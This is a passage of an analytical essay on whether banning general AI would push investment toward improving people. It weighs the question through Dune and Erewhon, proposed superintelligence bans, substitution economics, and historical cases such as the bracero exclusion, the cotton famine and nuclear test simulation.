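# Would Banning General AI Shift the Pressure to Improve onto People? Evidence from Earlier Technology Prohibitions

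## The claim and the five premises it rests on

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at it. Campaigners and legislators have proposed to ban superintelligence, and a few writers would ban general AI as well. Some people expect that, as a side effect of such a ban, the effort companies and governments now spend on improving machines would go into making people better thinkers, through training, selection, brain implants or genetic change.

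No country has banned general AI, so nobody can test the claim directly. But governments have prohibited or restricted many other technologies, and there are records of what replaced them.

### Two novels with different endings

The claim comes largely from fiction. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler describes a country that destroyed its advanced machines centuries before the narrator arrives. A scholar there had argued that machines would eventually supplant humanity. The scholar feared "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any machine then in existence (the passage is reprinted in *The Book of Machines Chapter 8*, a web essay on Butler). Civil war followed between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" and, by the narrator's account, halved the population. The victors scrapped every machine that had been in use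 for less than 271 years, a cut-off they settled by haggling, and outlawed all further invention.

Butler's Erewhonians then keep the older machines and go without the rest. Butler describes no scheme to train or breed people to do what the lost machines had done. The purge was also less thorough than the victors intended. They had invented new weapons to win the war, and although they burned the engineers' workshops and treatises, later scholars found enough fragments to work out, purely out of antiquarian interest, what the machines had been for.

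Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) depicts the outcome that the claim predicts. About ten thousand years before the story begins, humanity destroyed its computers in a revolt that Herbert named the Butlerian Jihad, and a religious commandment still forbids anyone to make "a machine in the likeness of a human mind". O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a critical study of the novels, explains that trained people now do the computers' work. Mentats, or human computers, learn to hold vast amounts of data and calculate probabilities from it. Navigators of the Spacing Guild study higher mathematics and take a drug, melange, that gives them enough foresight to steer ships between the stars. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, teach minute observation and control over the body. They have also arranged matings over many generations to produce what an appendix to the novel calls a "super-Mentat".

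Herbert gives the reason for this in the first scene, where an elder of the sisterhood tells the young hero that the revolt "took away a crutch" and "forced human minds to develop". On this view, machines had stunted human ability, which grew once the machines were gone. *Dune notes*, a commentary that collects the relevant passages from the series, argues that dependence was the rebels' grievance throughout. One later character complains that people had let machines usurp "our sense of beauty" and, with it, their capacity to judge.

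Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* offers another reading of the books, in which the rebels feared the people who controlled the machines, and the ban was mainly a convenience that let Herbert write about power and society without imagining the AI of the distant future. The text gives this some support, since the same elder says that thinking machines "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In a 1968 newspaper article, which O'Reilly quotes, Herbert also imagined a real revolt against computers, caused by the use of stored data to persecute people with unpopular views. If the ban was a convenience, Herbert's superhuman calculators exist to serve the plot, and *Dune* is hardly even a considered guess about what a ban would do.

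Herbert set up conditions that favor the claim. The ban in *Dune* has lasted ten thousand years and covers nearly all computers, even calculators, so no legal machine can take over the work. Training and the drug melange give people powers that no known training or drug provides. Even so, some people still want machines. In a later novel, a ruler who has come to distrust her Mentat longs for "a compliant machine" instead, and engineers on the planet Ix build forbidden devices.

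### Who wants a ban in reality

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel called for a ban in earnest in 2021, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*. He wants to ban "strong" AI, which is general enough to reason and act as a human would, because he believes such a mind would debase humanity merely by existing. He wants governments to treat it as they treat human-animal hybrids, which scientists could make but which, he says, the international community agrees are abominations. He thinks the usual argument against strong AI, that it carries a small chance of an enormous catastrophe, persuades nobody, because an optimist can always answer with a small chance of an enormous benefit.

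Hoel makes no prediction about human improvement, and two parts of his proposal give some reason to doubt that a ban would increase the pressure for it. First, developers would have to show that an AI system is specialised and cannot pass certain general tests, so self-driving cars and other narrow AI (AI built for one kind of task) would stay legal and could do some of the work that general AI would have done. Second, his moral argument for the ban rests on human dignity, which people also commonly cite when they object to altering human beings. A public that outlawed general AI for Hoel's reasons might well outlaw human engineering too.

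Later proposals are more concrete, and most aim at superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. At least 71,390 people have signed. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that they include the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Miotti also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits, up to a ban.

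The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted terms for an international ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications in use. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

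US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also halt development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the ban would extend to systems short of superintelligence if they had "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, though Casar said it would not pause all AI. The bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress, and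 President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States has to win.

Less sweeping bills have followed. On 4 December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on the most advanced AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before any advanced model's release. These are restrictions, which forbid some uses or some models, and none is law yet. The claim supposes a prohibition on general AI itself, which would go further than almost anything now before a legislature. The Sanders–Casar bill might come close, depending on how a court read "exceeds human cognitive ability".

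### What "shifting onto people" can mean

Someone who says that a ban on general AI would "shift the burden onto people" might mean any of several responses. Suppose a law firm uses AI to review contracts and a ban takes it away. The firm could hire more paralegals, teach its current ones a faster method, or divide the work so that each checks only one type of clause. In principle, it could also want paralegals with memories improved beyond the normal human range by drugs, implants or embryo selection.

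Design pressure is the incentive to invest in making a machine or a person perform better. Training, reorganisation and biological alteration involve it. Hiring does not, because taking on forty paralegals adds workers without making any of them more able. A rise in employment after a ban is therefore not evidence for the claim unless someone shows that the workers, or the way they worked, also changed.

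Retraining and biological alteration also need separate evidence. A firm can retrain a paralegal in months and collect the benefit itself, but it cannot wait two decades for a child with selected genes to grow up, and it would have no control over that person afterwards. A ban could easily lead to a lot of retraining and no genetic change. *Dune* mixes the two: schooling produces the Mentats, the sisterhood's breeding programme alters biology, and the Guild's navigators need both a mathematical education and a drug.

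### The premises

A ban puts design pressure on people only if five premises are true. "The task" means what people used the prohibited technology to do, and a "permitted machine" is one that can do some or all of the task and that the ban leaves legal.

1. People still want the task done after the ban. This is false if the task was worth doing only because the machine made it cheap.

2. The ban holds. This is false if enough developers carry on in secret, or in countries that allow the technology, to keep users supplied.

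3. No permitted machine does the task at a bearable cost. This is false if narrow AI, ordinary software or some older device does it well enough at a price that users will pay.

4. People can do the task instead. This is false if the task needs more speed, memory or labour than any affordable number of people could supply, however good their training.

5. Those who want the task done respond by changing people, beyond hiring more of them, and do so more than they would have without a ban. This is false if recruitment is enough, or if people would have trained and altered themselves just as much in a world with general AI.

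The comparison in the fifth premise is easy to overlook. General AI may itself push people to improve, because workers who compete with machines have a reason to study harder or, eventually, to consider an implant. A ban would remove that reason. It could also slow the genetics and neuroscience research that enhancement depends on, if general AI would have sped that research up. Anyone who observes a boom in training after a ban still has to ask how large the boom would have been without the ban.

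Some of the premises are in tension. If ordinary people can already do the task comfortably, the fourth premise holds but the fifth is doubtful, because employers can simply hire more people. If the task is far beyond anyone, investing in people won't help. The pressure to improve people should be strongest for tasks that ordinary workers can't quite do but more capable workers could. It is uncertain how much of general AI's work is of this kind.

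A broader ban would also be harder to enforce. Including narrow AI would leave fewer permitted machines, which helps the third premise, but it would give many more people a reason to evade the ban or vote it down. Miotti argues that a ban confined to superintelligence is enforceable for now, because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and satellites can see the data centres. He also warns that within a few years better algorithms and smaller hardware could prevent inspectors from detecting the necessary resources. A ban that holds for only five years is probably too short for the second premise, because training programmes might respond in that time but nobody would plan a generation of children around it.

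The claim needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each can add up to serious doubt about the claim. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and in practice each premise will be true of some tasks and false of others.

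### Where the work can go instead

After a ban, the task may go undone, either because users no longer want it enough (the first premise fails) or because people cannot do it (the fourth fails). If the task still gets done, the substitute, meaning whatever does the task in place of the prohibited technology, is either a machine or a person. If it is a machine that the law permits, the third premise fails. If it is a machine that the law forbids, the second fails, and the work has gone underground or abroad. The work reaches people only when all these routes are closed or cost too much, and even then hiring may be the cheapest response.

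Moving abroad is an option only while the ban is national. A user in a country with a ban could buy the service online from a country without one. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call the objection from some in the technology industry that a mandatory American pause would come without an international agreement. To address this, the Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements. A worldwide ban would leave only the underground route, which is harder for a technology whose data centres need as much power as a small city.

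These alternatives are available sooner than improvements in people. Dropping a task takes no investment, and a permitted machine or a foreign supplier may already exist when the ban takes effect. Engineers who may no longer work on general AI will also more readily improve permitted machines than take up teaching or genetics, because they already know how to write software.

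## The economics of removing one input

Under a least-cost rule, someone who still wants a task done after a ban picks the cheapest remaining legal method, or gives the task up if even that method costs more than the task is worth. Real buyers don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how heavily the claim depends on its third premise, that no permitted machine does the task at a bearable cost.

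### Who does the task after a ban

Suppose reviewing a contract costs 1 if the banned AI does it, 3 if a permitted machine does it and 30 if a person does it. Before the ban, AI reviews every contract whose review is worth more than 1. After the ban, the outcome depends on what the review is worth and whether the permitted machine exists.

| Worth of the task | Before the ban | After the ban, with a permitted machine | After the ban, without one |
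|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | Nobody | Nobody |
| 20 | AI | Permitted machine | Nobody |
| 50 | AI | Permitted machine | A person |

When the permitted machine is on sale, people get none of the review work, because even a client who would pay 50 prefers to pay 3. If the machine is unavailable, people do only the reviews worth more than 30 to the client, and the rest go undone. Many of the tasks given to AI are probably in the top row.

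Suppose, using the same numbers, that a training course halves the cost of a human review, from 30 to 15. The course saves nothing while AI is available at 1 or a permitted machine at 3. Once both are gone, it saves 15 on every review worth 50 and makes the review worth 20 worth buying, for a gain of 5. So a ban can create design pressure on people where there was none before, and to that extent the claim is sound. But the return on the course is fragile, because if someone finds a legal machine that costs less than 15, the work will go to the machine.

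In practice, if many clients turned to people at once, wages would rise and a review might cost 45 instead of 30. Some clients would then stop buying reviews, but halving the cost would save the others 22.5 per review instead of 15, so training would pay better.

### How much labour replaces a machine

The least-cost rule treats machines and people as complete alternatives, whereas most work uses some of both. Economists describe the mixture with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution. With M for machines and L for labour, weighted equally, output Y is

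$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If machines become 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, producers cut the ratio of machines to labour by about σ per cent.

Start with 100 units of each input. Output is then 100, whatever σ is. Now set M to zero. If σ is above 1, the machine term simply disappears, and the labour needed to bring output back to 100 is

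$$L=100\times 2^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 2 and the labour required is 400 units. At 5, the exponent is 1.25 and the requirement is about 238 units. With perfect substitutes it would be 200, because 100 extra units of labour would replace 100 units of machinery. The requirement rises steeply as the elasticity falls towards 1, reaching 204,800 units at 1.1. At 1 or below, output without machines is zero however much labour is added, just as a bakery without an oven produces no bread. In that case the fourth premise, that people can do the task instead, is false.

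A ban that leaves some machines in use is much milder. If M falls to 25 instead of zero, 225 units of labour restore output at an elasticity of 2, and 400 do so at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, extra labour still cannot restore output, which cannot exceed 50 however many people are added.

A "unit of labour" in this formula is an amount of work, so 400 units could mean four times as many people, or the original 100 people each doing four times as much. A single law firm can reach 400 units by hiring, but a whole country can't quadruple its workforce, and if many industries lost their machines together, they would compete for the same people. That shortage is a better reason to expect pressure to improve people than anything in the single-firm case, although a fourfold gain is a lot to expect from training.

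The price of the output would also rise, so buyers would buy less of it. If a unit of either input costs 1, a unit of output costs 2 before the ban and, at an elasticity of substitution of 2, costs 4 after it. Each unit of output would take four units of labour instead of one, so if sales fell by more than three quarters, the industry would employ fewer people than before the ban. In general, employment rises after the loss of the machines only if the elasticity of substitution is larger than the elasticity of demand, which measures how sharply purchases fall when the price rises. The first premise, that people still want the task done, therefore depends partly on price.

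### What inventors do when an input becomes scarce

The analysis so far has assumed that the abilities of machines and people are fixed. The theory of directed technical change is about which inputs inventors try to make more productive, so it bears on the fifth premise, that the response is to change people.

The idea goes back to 1932, when the British economist John Hicks argued that a change in relative prices spurs invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor [input] which has become relatively expensive". The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu quotes this passage in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). If wages rise, for example, inventors look for ways to use fewer workers. By the same logic, they would look for ways to use fewer machines if machines became expensive.

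Inventors respond to the number of potential customers as well as to price. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, separates a price effect, which draws invention towards scarce inputs, from a market-size effect, which draws it towards abundant ones. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, tested the theory on the British cotton industry. That paper also has the clearest summary of the model.

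Imagine two goods, each with its own raw material and its own machinery. An engineering firm pays a fixed cost to design a new machine for one of them, takes out a permanent patent, and sells the machine to everyone who uses that raw material. The value of the design is

$$V=\frac{\beta\,p^{1/\alpha}\,Z}{r}$$

where Z is the quantity of the raw material in use, p is the price of the good made from it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. If the raw material becomes more abundant, Z rises and the design has more users. But more of the good then reaches the market, so p falls and each user will pay less for the machine.

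When buyers switch easily between the two goods, p hardly falls, so the effect of the larger market outweighs the price effect. In the model this happens when the elasticity is above 1, and inventors then work on the abundant input. Below 1, the price effect is stronger and they work on the scarce one. Above 2, the new inventions are so useful that the abundant input ends up more expensive, relative to the scarce one, than it was before it became abundant. Acemoglu calls this strong induced bias.

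Suppose the two inputs are AI and people, and a ban makes AI scarce. People then become relatively abundant, even though their number has not changed. If the elasticity is above 1, inventors should turn to whatever makes people more productive, which is close to the claim. If it is below 1, they should try to get more out of the machines that remain. Either way, technology shifts in favour of labour, in that a worker's contribution rises relative to a machine's. But better spreadsheets and clearer forms make people more productive, as do training and implants, and the theory gives no reason to expect inventors to prefer implants.

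Scarcity may redirect invention without speeding it up overall. In the 2010 paper, Acemoglu shows that the overall effect depends on how an invention changes the marginal product of labour, meaning the output that one more worker would add. A fruit-picking machine lowers it because the farm has less use for another picker, while a better ladder raises it. Scarce labour therefore encourages inventions like the machine and discourages inventions like the ladder, because there are fewer workers to use them. In most standard models of economic growth, technology resembles the ladder, so a shortage of workers slows progress.

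Acemoglu remarks that labour has no special place in the mathematics, so the same reasoning applies to machines. A shortage of machines should then encourage any advance that lowers the value of one more machine. A course that teaches accountants to audit without AI would be such an advance, but a ban would shrink the market for courses that teach them to supervise AI, which do not lower its value. The net effect of a ban on training is therefore the new training it prompts minus the training it makes pointless.

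The same paper also shows that in a fully competitive economy, where every firm chooses its own technology, a small change in scarcity cannot bring about an advance. The firms had already picked the technology that gave the most output, net of its cost, from the inputs they had, so a small step away from it gains nothing at those inputs. Scarcity can cause progress only if something was holding technology below its best level, such as a monopoly supplier or rivals copying ideas for free. An elder in *Dune* says that the revolt against computers took away a crutch. That claim depends on a similar assumption, that people had been neglecting their minds by more than was good for them and that losing the machines corrected the mistake.

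### Why people may attract less investment than machines

In the directed-change model, the inventor owns a patent and the customer owns the machine, but nobody owns a trained worker. An employer who pays for a two-year course may see the graduate leave for a competitor who spent nothing on training and can afford a slightly higher salary. Many workers pay for the course themselves, but those without savings may be unable to borrow against future wages. Investment in people therefore tends to fall short of what the gain in output would justify, with or without a ban.

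Some products meant to improve people fit the model better. A company can patent a drug or an implant and sell it to millions of customers, as an engineering firm sells harvesters, so if a ban enlarged the market for mental ability, these firms would have the usual reason to respond. Selecting or altering embryos fits less well because the return comes so late. Suppose a child born under such a scheme starts work in 25 years. At 5 per cent interest, a gain then is worth about 30 per cent of the same gain today, or about 8 per cent if the ban also has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year. These rates are only illustrative, and parents may want able children for reasons unrelated to wages, but both discounts would be much smaller for a machine that pays for itself in three years.

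### When American farms lost their Mexican workers

The best-studied test of these ideas is a reverse case, in which the government removed workers rather than machines. From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed American farms to hire Mexican labourers, called braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration made braceros much more expensive in March 1962 by raising the wage farmers had to offer, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. Both administrations wanted to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

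The policy did neither, according to Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. They searched government archives for counts of braceros in each state, which nobody had assembled before, and measured each state's exposure by the braceros' share of its seasonal farm labour in 1955. They then compared changes in wages and employment in more and less exposed states after 1964. The share was above 20 per cent in six states, including California and Texas. If those states had followed the same trend as the others until the exclusion and then diverged, the exclusion would be the likely cause.

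Clemens and colleagues also calculated how much wages should have risen if farms had been unable to adapt. They used a production function of the same family as the one above, with an elasticity of 1.6 taken from estimates for postwar American farming. (In the example with 100 units of each input, replacing the lost machines at this elasticity would take about 635 units of labour.) In a state where braceros made up 30 per cent of the workforce, wages should have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers could change nothing, and by about 3 per cent if they could buy more of their existing equipment but could not change their methods or crops. Instead, hourly pay in such a state fell by an estimated 2.5 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The margin of error extends to a rise of little more than 1 per cent, which rules out both predictions. Employment of American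 seasonal workers did not rise measurably either.

Farmers had turned to machines where they could. Mechanical tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the harvest per worker, but few growers had bought one. Once the braceros left, adoption rose very rapidly in California, where growers had relied on them most, with no similar jump in Ohio, where growers had employed almost none. Clemens and colleagues found weaker signs of the same shift in cotton picking and in preparing fields for sugar beet.

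This explains why pay did not change. Suppose that some tomato fields depend on hand-pickers while others use a harvester and a smaller crew. When workers leave, growers switch land from hand-picking to harvesters until the remaining workers are enough. Each acre still picked by hand keeps the same crew, so an extra picker is worth no more than before, and growers have no reason to raise wages.

No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers or citrus. For five of those six crops, production in the exposed states fell sharply relative to other states and stayed down. The growers could have recruited Americans at a higher wage, but apparently preferred to grow less. Under the least-cost rule, tomatoes correspond to the task worth 20 that a permitted machine can do at a cost of 3, and asparagus corresponds to the same task when no such machine exists.

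Clemens and colleagues checked whether wages could have stayed flat because unauthorised workers replaced the braceros. More than 99.5 per cent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered their return to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the years soon after the exclusion. This check is less secure than the main result because the counts that include unauthorised workers are missing for 11 of the 46 states. The pattern of support in Congress also weighs against the possibility that farmers stopped defending the programme because new machines had already made braceros unnecessary. The support that collapsed in 1963 came from states that did not use the programme, while members from the heavily dependent states continued to back it.

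In 1966 the Labor Department announced that excluding braceros had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. Its evidence, as Clemens and colleagues recount, was that seasonal employment of Americans had risen in California, Michigan and Texas. But it did not compare those states with states that had never had braceros, where employment rose similarly.

Design pressure in the full sense would lead to new inventions as well as the adoption of existing harvesters. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2023) found a sharp increase in new inventions. San used a computer search of patent texts to assign each patent to a crop, and compared crops that had depended heavily on foreign workers with crops that had not. The main sample has 16 crops and 2,563 American patents on harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. The share of seasonal work done by foreigners in 1964 ranged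 from 55 per cent for lettuce to 2 per cent for tobacco.

For each additional percentage point of foreign labour before the exclusion, a crop had about 3.3 per cent more patents a year afterwards. A crop whose foreign labour share had been one standard deviation (16.4 points) higher had about 71 per cent more, or nearly three extra patents a year on top of a previous average of four. The effect peaked three or four years after the programme ended and lasted at least fifteen, so inventors were doing more than filing designs they already had. When San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the increase per percentage point was smaller, at 2.3 per cent.

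Sixteen crops is a small sample, and lettuce growers might have been about to mechanise anyway. San therefore predicted each crop's exposure from how far its growing areas lay from the Mexican border and how many people of Mexican origin lived there in 1940, neither of which should otherwise affect the timing of inventions. This gave estimated increases in patents of 3.0 to 4.9 per cent per point of exposure. The increases were also larger for tasks that took more labour, which fits the theory. Harvesting took about half of all working hours on these crops, and patents on it rose by 3.1 per cent per point. Cultivation took about a quarter of the hours, and the estimate was 0.9 per cent. San found no increase for working the soil, which took about 15 per cent of the hours.

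None of this made the farmers better off. In states that had used braceros, land values in the counties most exposed to the exclusion fell relative to other counties and had not recovered by 1982. The inventions reduced the loss but did not make up for it, which is roughly what one would expect from Acemoglu's result on competitive economies.

San also argues that if plentiful labour discourages labour-saving inventions, AI that puts people out of work weakens the incentive to develop more AI by making labour cheaper. By the same reasoning, a ban on general AI would keep workers scarcer, which should strengthen the incentive to invent permitted machines that save labour. Those machines would compete with the trained or altered people described in the claim.

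### When British mills lost American cotton

The case in Hanlon's study is closer to a ban on AI in one respect, because the lost input was a material and its replacement was an inferior variety of the same material. In 1860 the American South supplied 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 per cent. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and India's share of imports reached 74 per cent in 1862. Output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

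Indian cotton was a poor substitute for American cotton. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, it arrived dirty and tightly compressed, and the gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut the fibre. Hanlon therefore looked at patents for the three types of machine that dealt with these problems: gins, machines that open and beat the fibre, and carding machines that remove dirt. Before the war, these machines accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of the patents in Hanlon's sample of preparation and spinning technologies. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6 per cent by 1867. Patents on the three roughly tripled relative to patents on 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning cotton.

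The machines reached the mills as well. Dobson & Barlow, a large engineering firm that had made no gins before the war, went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. The price of Indian cotton relative to American fell at first, as expected of a suddenly abundant material, then returned to its pre-war level in 1863 while India was still the main supplier. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American, but their share of the market was too small to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low for most of the period. This contrast is good evidence for the market-size effect, but it is less conclusive about strong induced bias because estimates of the elasticity between American and Indian cotton range from just under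 2 to more than 5.5, and the higher ones are imprecise.

The incentive to invent also depended on how long people expected the shortage to last. By August 1862 *The Economist* was warning that Southern cotton might be scarcer and costlier "for some time to come and perhaps for ever", since nobody knew how the end of slavery would affect the plantations. An engineer who expected the blockade to last six months would have had little reason to design a gin. An AI ban that seemed unlikely to last would similarly discourage investment in people.

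The inventors improved the machines that handled Indian cotton, but the cotton itself hardly changed. If anything, it got worse during the war, because high prices tempted dealers to bulk it out with seeds, stones and sea water. Growers in India tried a biological solution, planting American varieties, but succeeded only in limited areas such as Dharwar. If people would be to a world without general AI what Indian cotton was to the mills, this precedent suggests that improvement would go into the tools and procedures ordinary people use more than into people themselves.

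### Whether the effect works in reverse

Machines replaced people on American farms, and new machines helped one material replace another in the Lancashire mills. The claim requires people to replace machines, which the equations allow because either input can take either role. Some restrictions on machines have created work for people. Acemoglu mentions an older example from the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested that China gave up a sophisticated spinning wheel, used for hemp in the fourteenth century, and never applied it to cotton, largely because labour was so cheap. Spinning cotton therefore required many workers, but nobody needed to make them better at it.

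The bracero case is a small test of whether employers improve people when an input disappears. Thousands of American farm workers remained in the exposed states, and growers could have tried to make them faster by training them or paying for speed. Neither Clemens and colleagues nor San measured training, so some growers may have tried this. But if they had made their workers much more productive, some of the gain would probably have shown up in pay, and pay in those states did not rise faster than elsewhere.

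An important difference between removing workers and removing machines is the supply of the replacement. Clemens and colleagues assume that farmers can buy any number of machines at the going price, which is reasonable for tomato harvesters because factories can build more. The supply of adults is nearly fixed for twenty years. If a ban removed machines from many industries at once, employers could draw people only from other work, so wages would rise. Higher wages would increase the reward for making each person more productive, so the pressure on people could be stronger than the bracero case in reverse would suggest. They would also lead more employers to do what the asparagus growers did.

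## Prohibitions after which the task was dropped or passed to another technology

When American farms lost their Mexican workers, tomato growers bought harvesters and asparagus growers produced less. Restrictions on a technology have sometimes had similar results, with the task passing to another technology or being dropped. The United States stopped its nuclear test explosions, and its weapons laboratories turned to computer simulation. India tried to reserve some weaving for hand weavers, but small powered looms came to make most of the country's cloth. The United States also banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, and travellers largely gave up supersonic flight. These cases bear mainly on the first premise, that people still want the task done, and the third, that no permitted machine does it at a bearable cost.

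### From test explosions to simulation

The United States set off 1,054 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Designers used the tests to learn whether a new weapon worked, and the results gave the military confidence in the weapons it already had. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended, and the country has not tested since. In 1996 Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate declined to ratify it, so the American ban is largely a policy that a later president could reverse.

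The government kept about 11,000 warheads and still wanted to know that they would work, so the first premise was true. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) replaced the tests. The plan was to inspect the ageing weapons more closely, run experiments that stopped just short of a nuclear explosion, and use the results to improve computer simulations of the whole process. The planners, whom Reis led, put the cost at $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing programme had cost.

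Weapons designers had used computers since the early 1950s, but fairly simple calculations were enough while they could test a design by exploding it. In 1993 the planners decided that within ten years they needed machines 10,000 times faster than the best available. Speeds would have to double about every nine months, instead of every 18 months as expected under Moore's law, the computer industry's rule of thumb.

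The laboratories got their machines. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) lists ASCI Red, which in 1996 became the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second (one teraflops), ASCI Purple, which reached the ten-year goal of 100 teraflops in 2005, and Roadrunner, which reached 1,000 in 2008. El Capitan, the world's fastest computer in 2025, runs at about 1.74 million teraflops, according to Harikrishnan's slides on nuclear simulation. The early machines and their software cost more than the department had expected. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999) that the estimate for the computing programme's first years had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, and projected a total of about $5.2 billion by 2004.

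Scientists used the new methods to answer some questions that might otherwise have required a nuclear test. A warhead contains a plutonium core, or pit, which conventional explosives compress to start the nuclear reaction. In the early 1990s scientists knew little about how pits aged, because the oldest plutonium metal was only about 50 years old. To speed up the ageing, researchers mixed a faster-decaying form of plutonium into the metal. Many experts expected bubbles of helium to merge into voids and weaken it. The bubbles formed but did not merge, and in 2006 the laboratories estimated that the pits in most types of weapon would last 85 years or more. The laboratories have also developed a modernised bomb, the B61-12, without a nuclear test.

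New designs are much harder to certify this way. The simulations still depend on data from the old tests, and *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (National Academies, 2023) warns that they are not predictive outside the range of those data. Even a change in how a part is made, or in the age of the weapon, might invalidate them. A kilogram of plutonium can release about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so a small error in an early stage can become a large error in the predicted explosion. The Arms Control Association (2025), which campaigns for a test ban, counts this limit as one of the ban's benefits, because without testing a country cannot confidently develop more advanced warheads.

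So the laboratories could replace much of what testing did for existing weapons, but less of what it did for new ones. It is hard to say how much the shortfall for new weapons mattered, because demand for new designs may have been weak anyway. After 2005 the laboratories drew up two concepts for a replacement warhead, and Congress declined to develop either.

The evidence that simulation works is also indirect, because nobody has test-exploded a refurbished warhead. Reis and colleagues judge the programme a success, but they all worked for the department that runs it. Three former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, told the Senate in 1999 that nobody had made the scientific case for doing without tests over the long term. In 2014, however, a congressional advisory panel found that the programme had so far sustained confidence in the weapons. According to the Congressional Research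 Service, the head of the nuclear weapons agency said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test.

The programme did invest in people. A 1993 law told the department to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, and the new experiments let scientists practise some of the skills that testing had required. But this was mostly meant to preserve existing expertise. An official said in Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) that the designers were ageing along with the weapons. Their approaching retirement was one reason for the ten-year deadline, since the department wanted better computers before it lost its most experienced people. Nobody seems to have proposed training designers to work without the computers.

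In 1992 the third premise would have looked true, since no existing computer could do the job. It became largely false because the ban created demand for a computer that could. Judging the same premise for general AI would require estimating what permitted machines could do after ten years of heavy spending, as well as what they can do on the day of the ban. Few users could pay for such an effort, though, whereas the buyer here was a government willing to spend billions of dollars a year on a single task.

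The moratorium may not last. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", though Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether he meant full explosions. The United States was still observing the moratorium in July 2026, according to GAO (2026). Exchange Monitor reports that a full underground test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare. So even a government that promised to stay ready to test has lost some of its ability to resume.

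### Cloth reserved for India's hand weavers

India's textile policy is closer to the claim because the government wanted people to do the work. From the 1950s it limited the number of looms big textile mills could install and reserved some kinds of cloth for hand weavers. Powerlooms, electrically driven looms found mostly in small workshops, also threatened the weavers. In March 1985 a minister told the upper house of parliament that handlooms could not compete with mills or powerlooms (Rajya Sabha's *The Handloom (Reservation of Articles for Production) Bill, 1984* (1985)).

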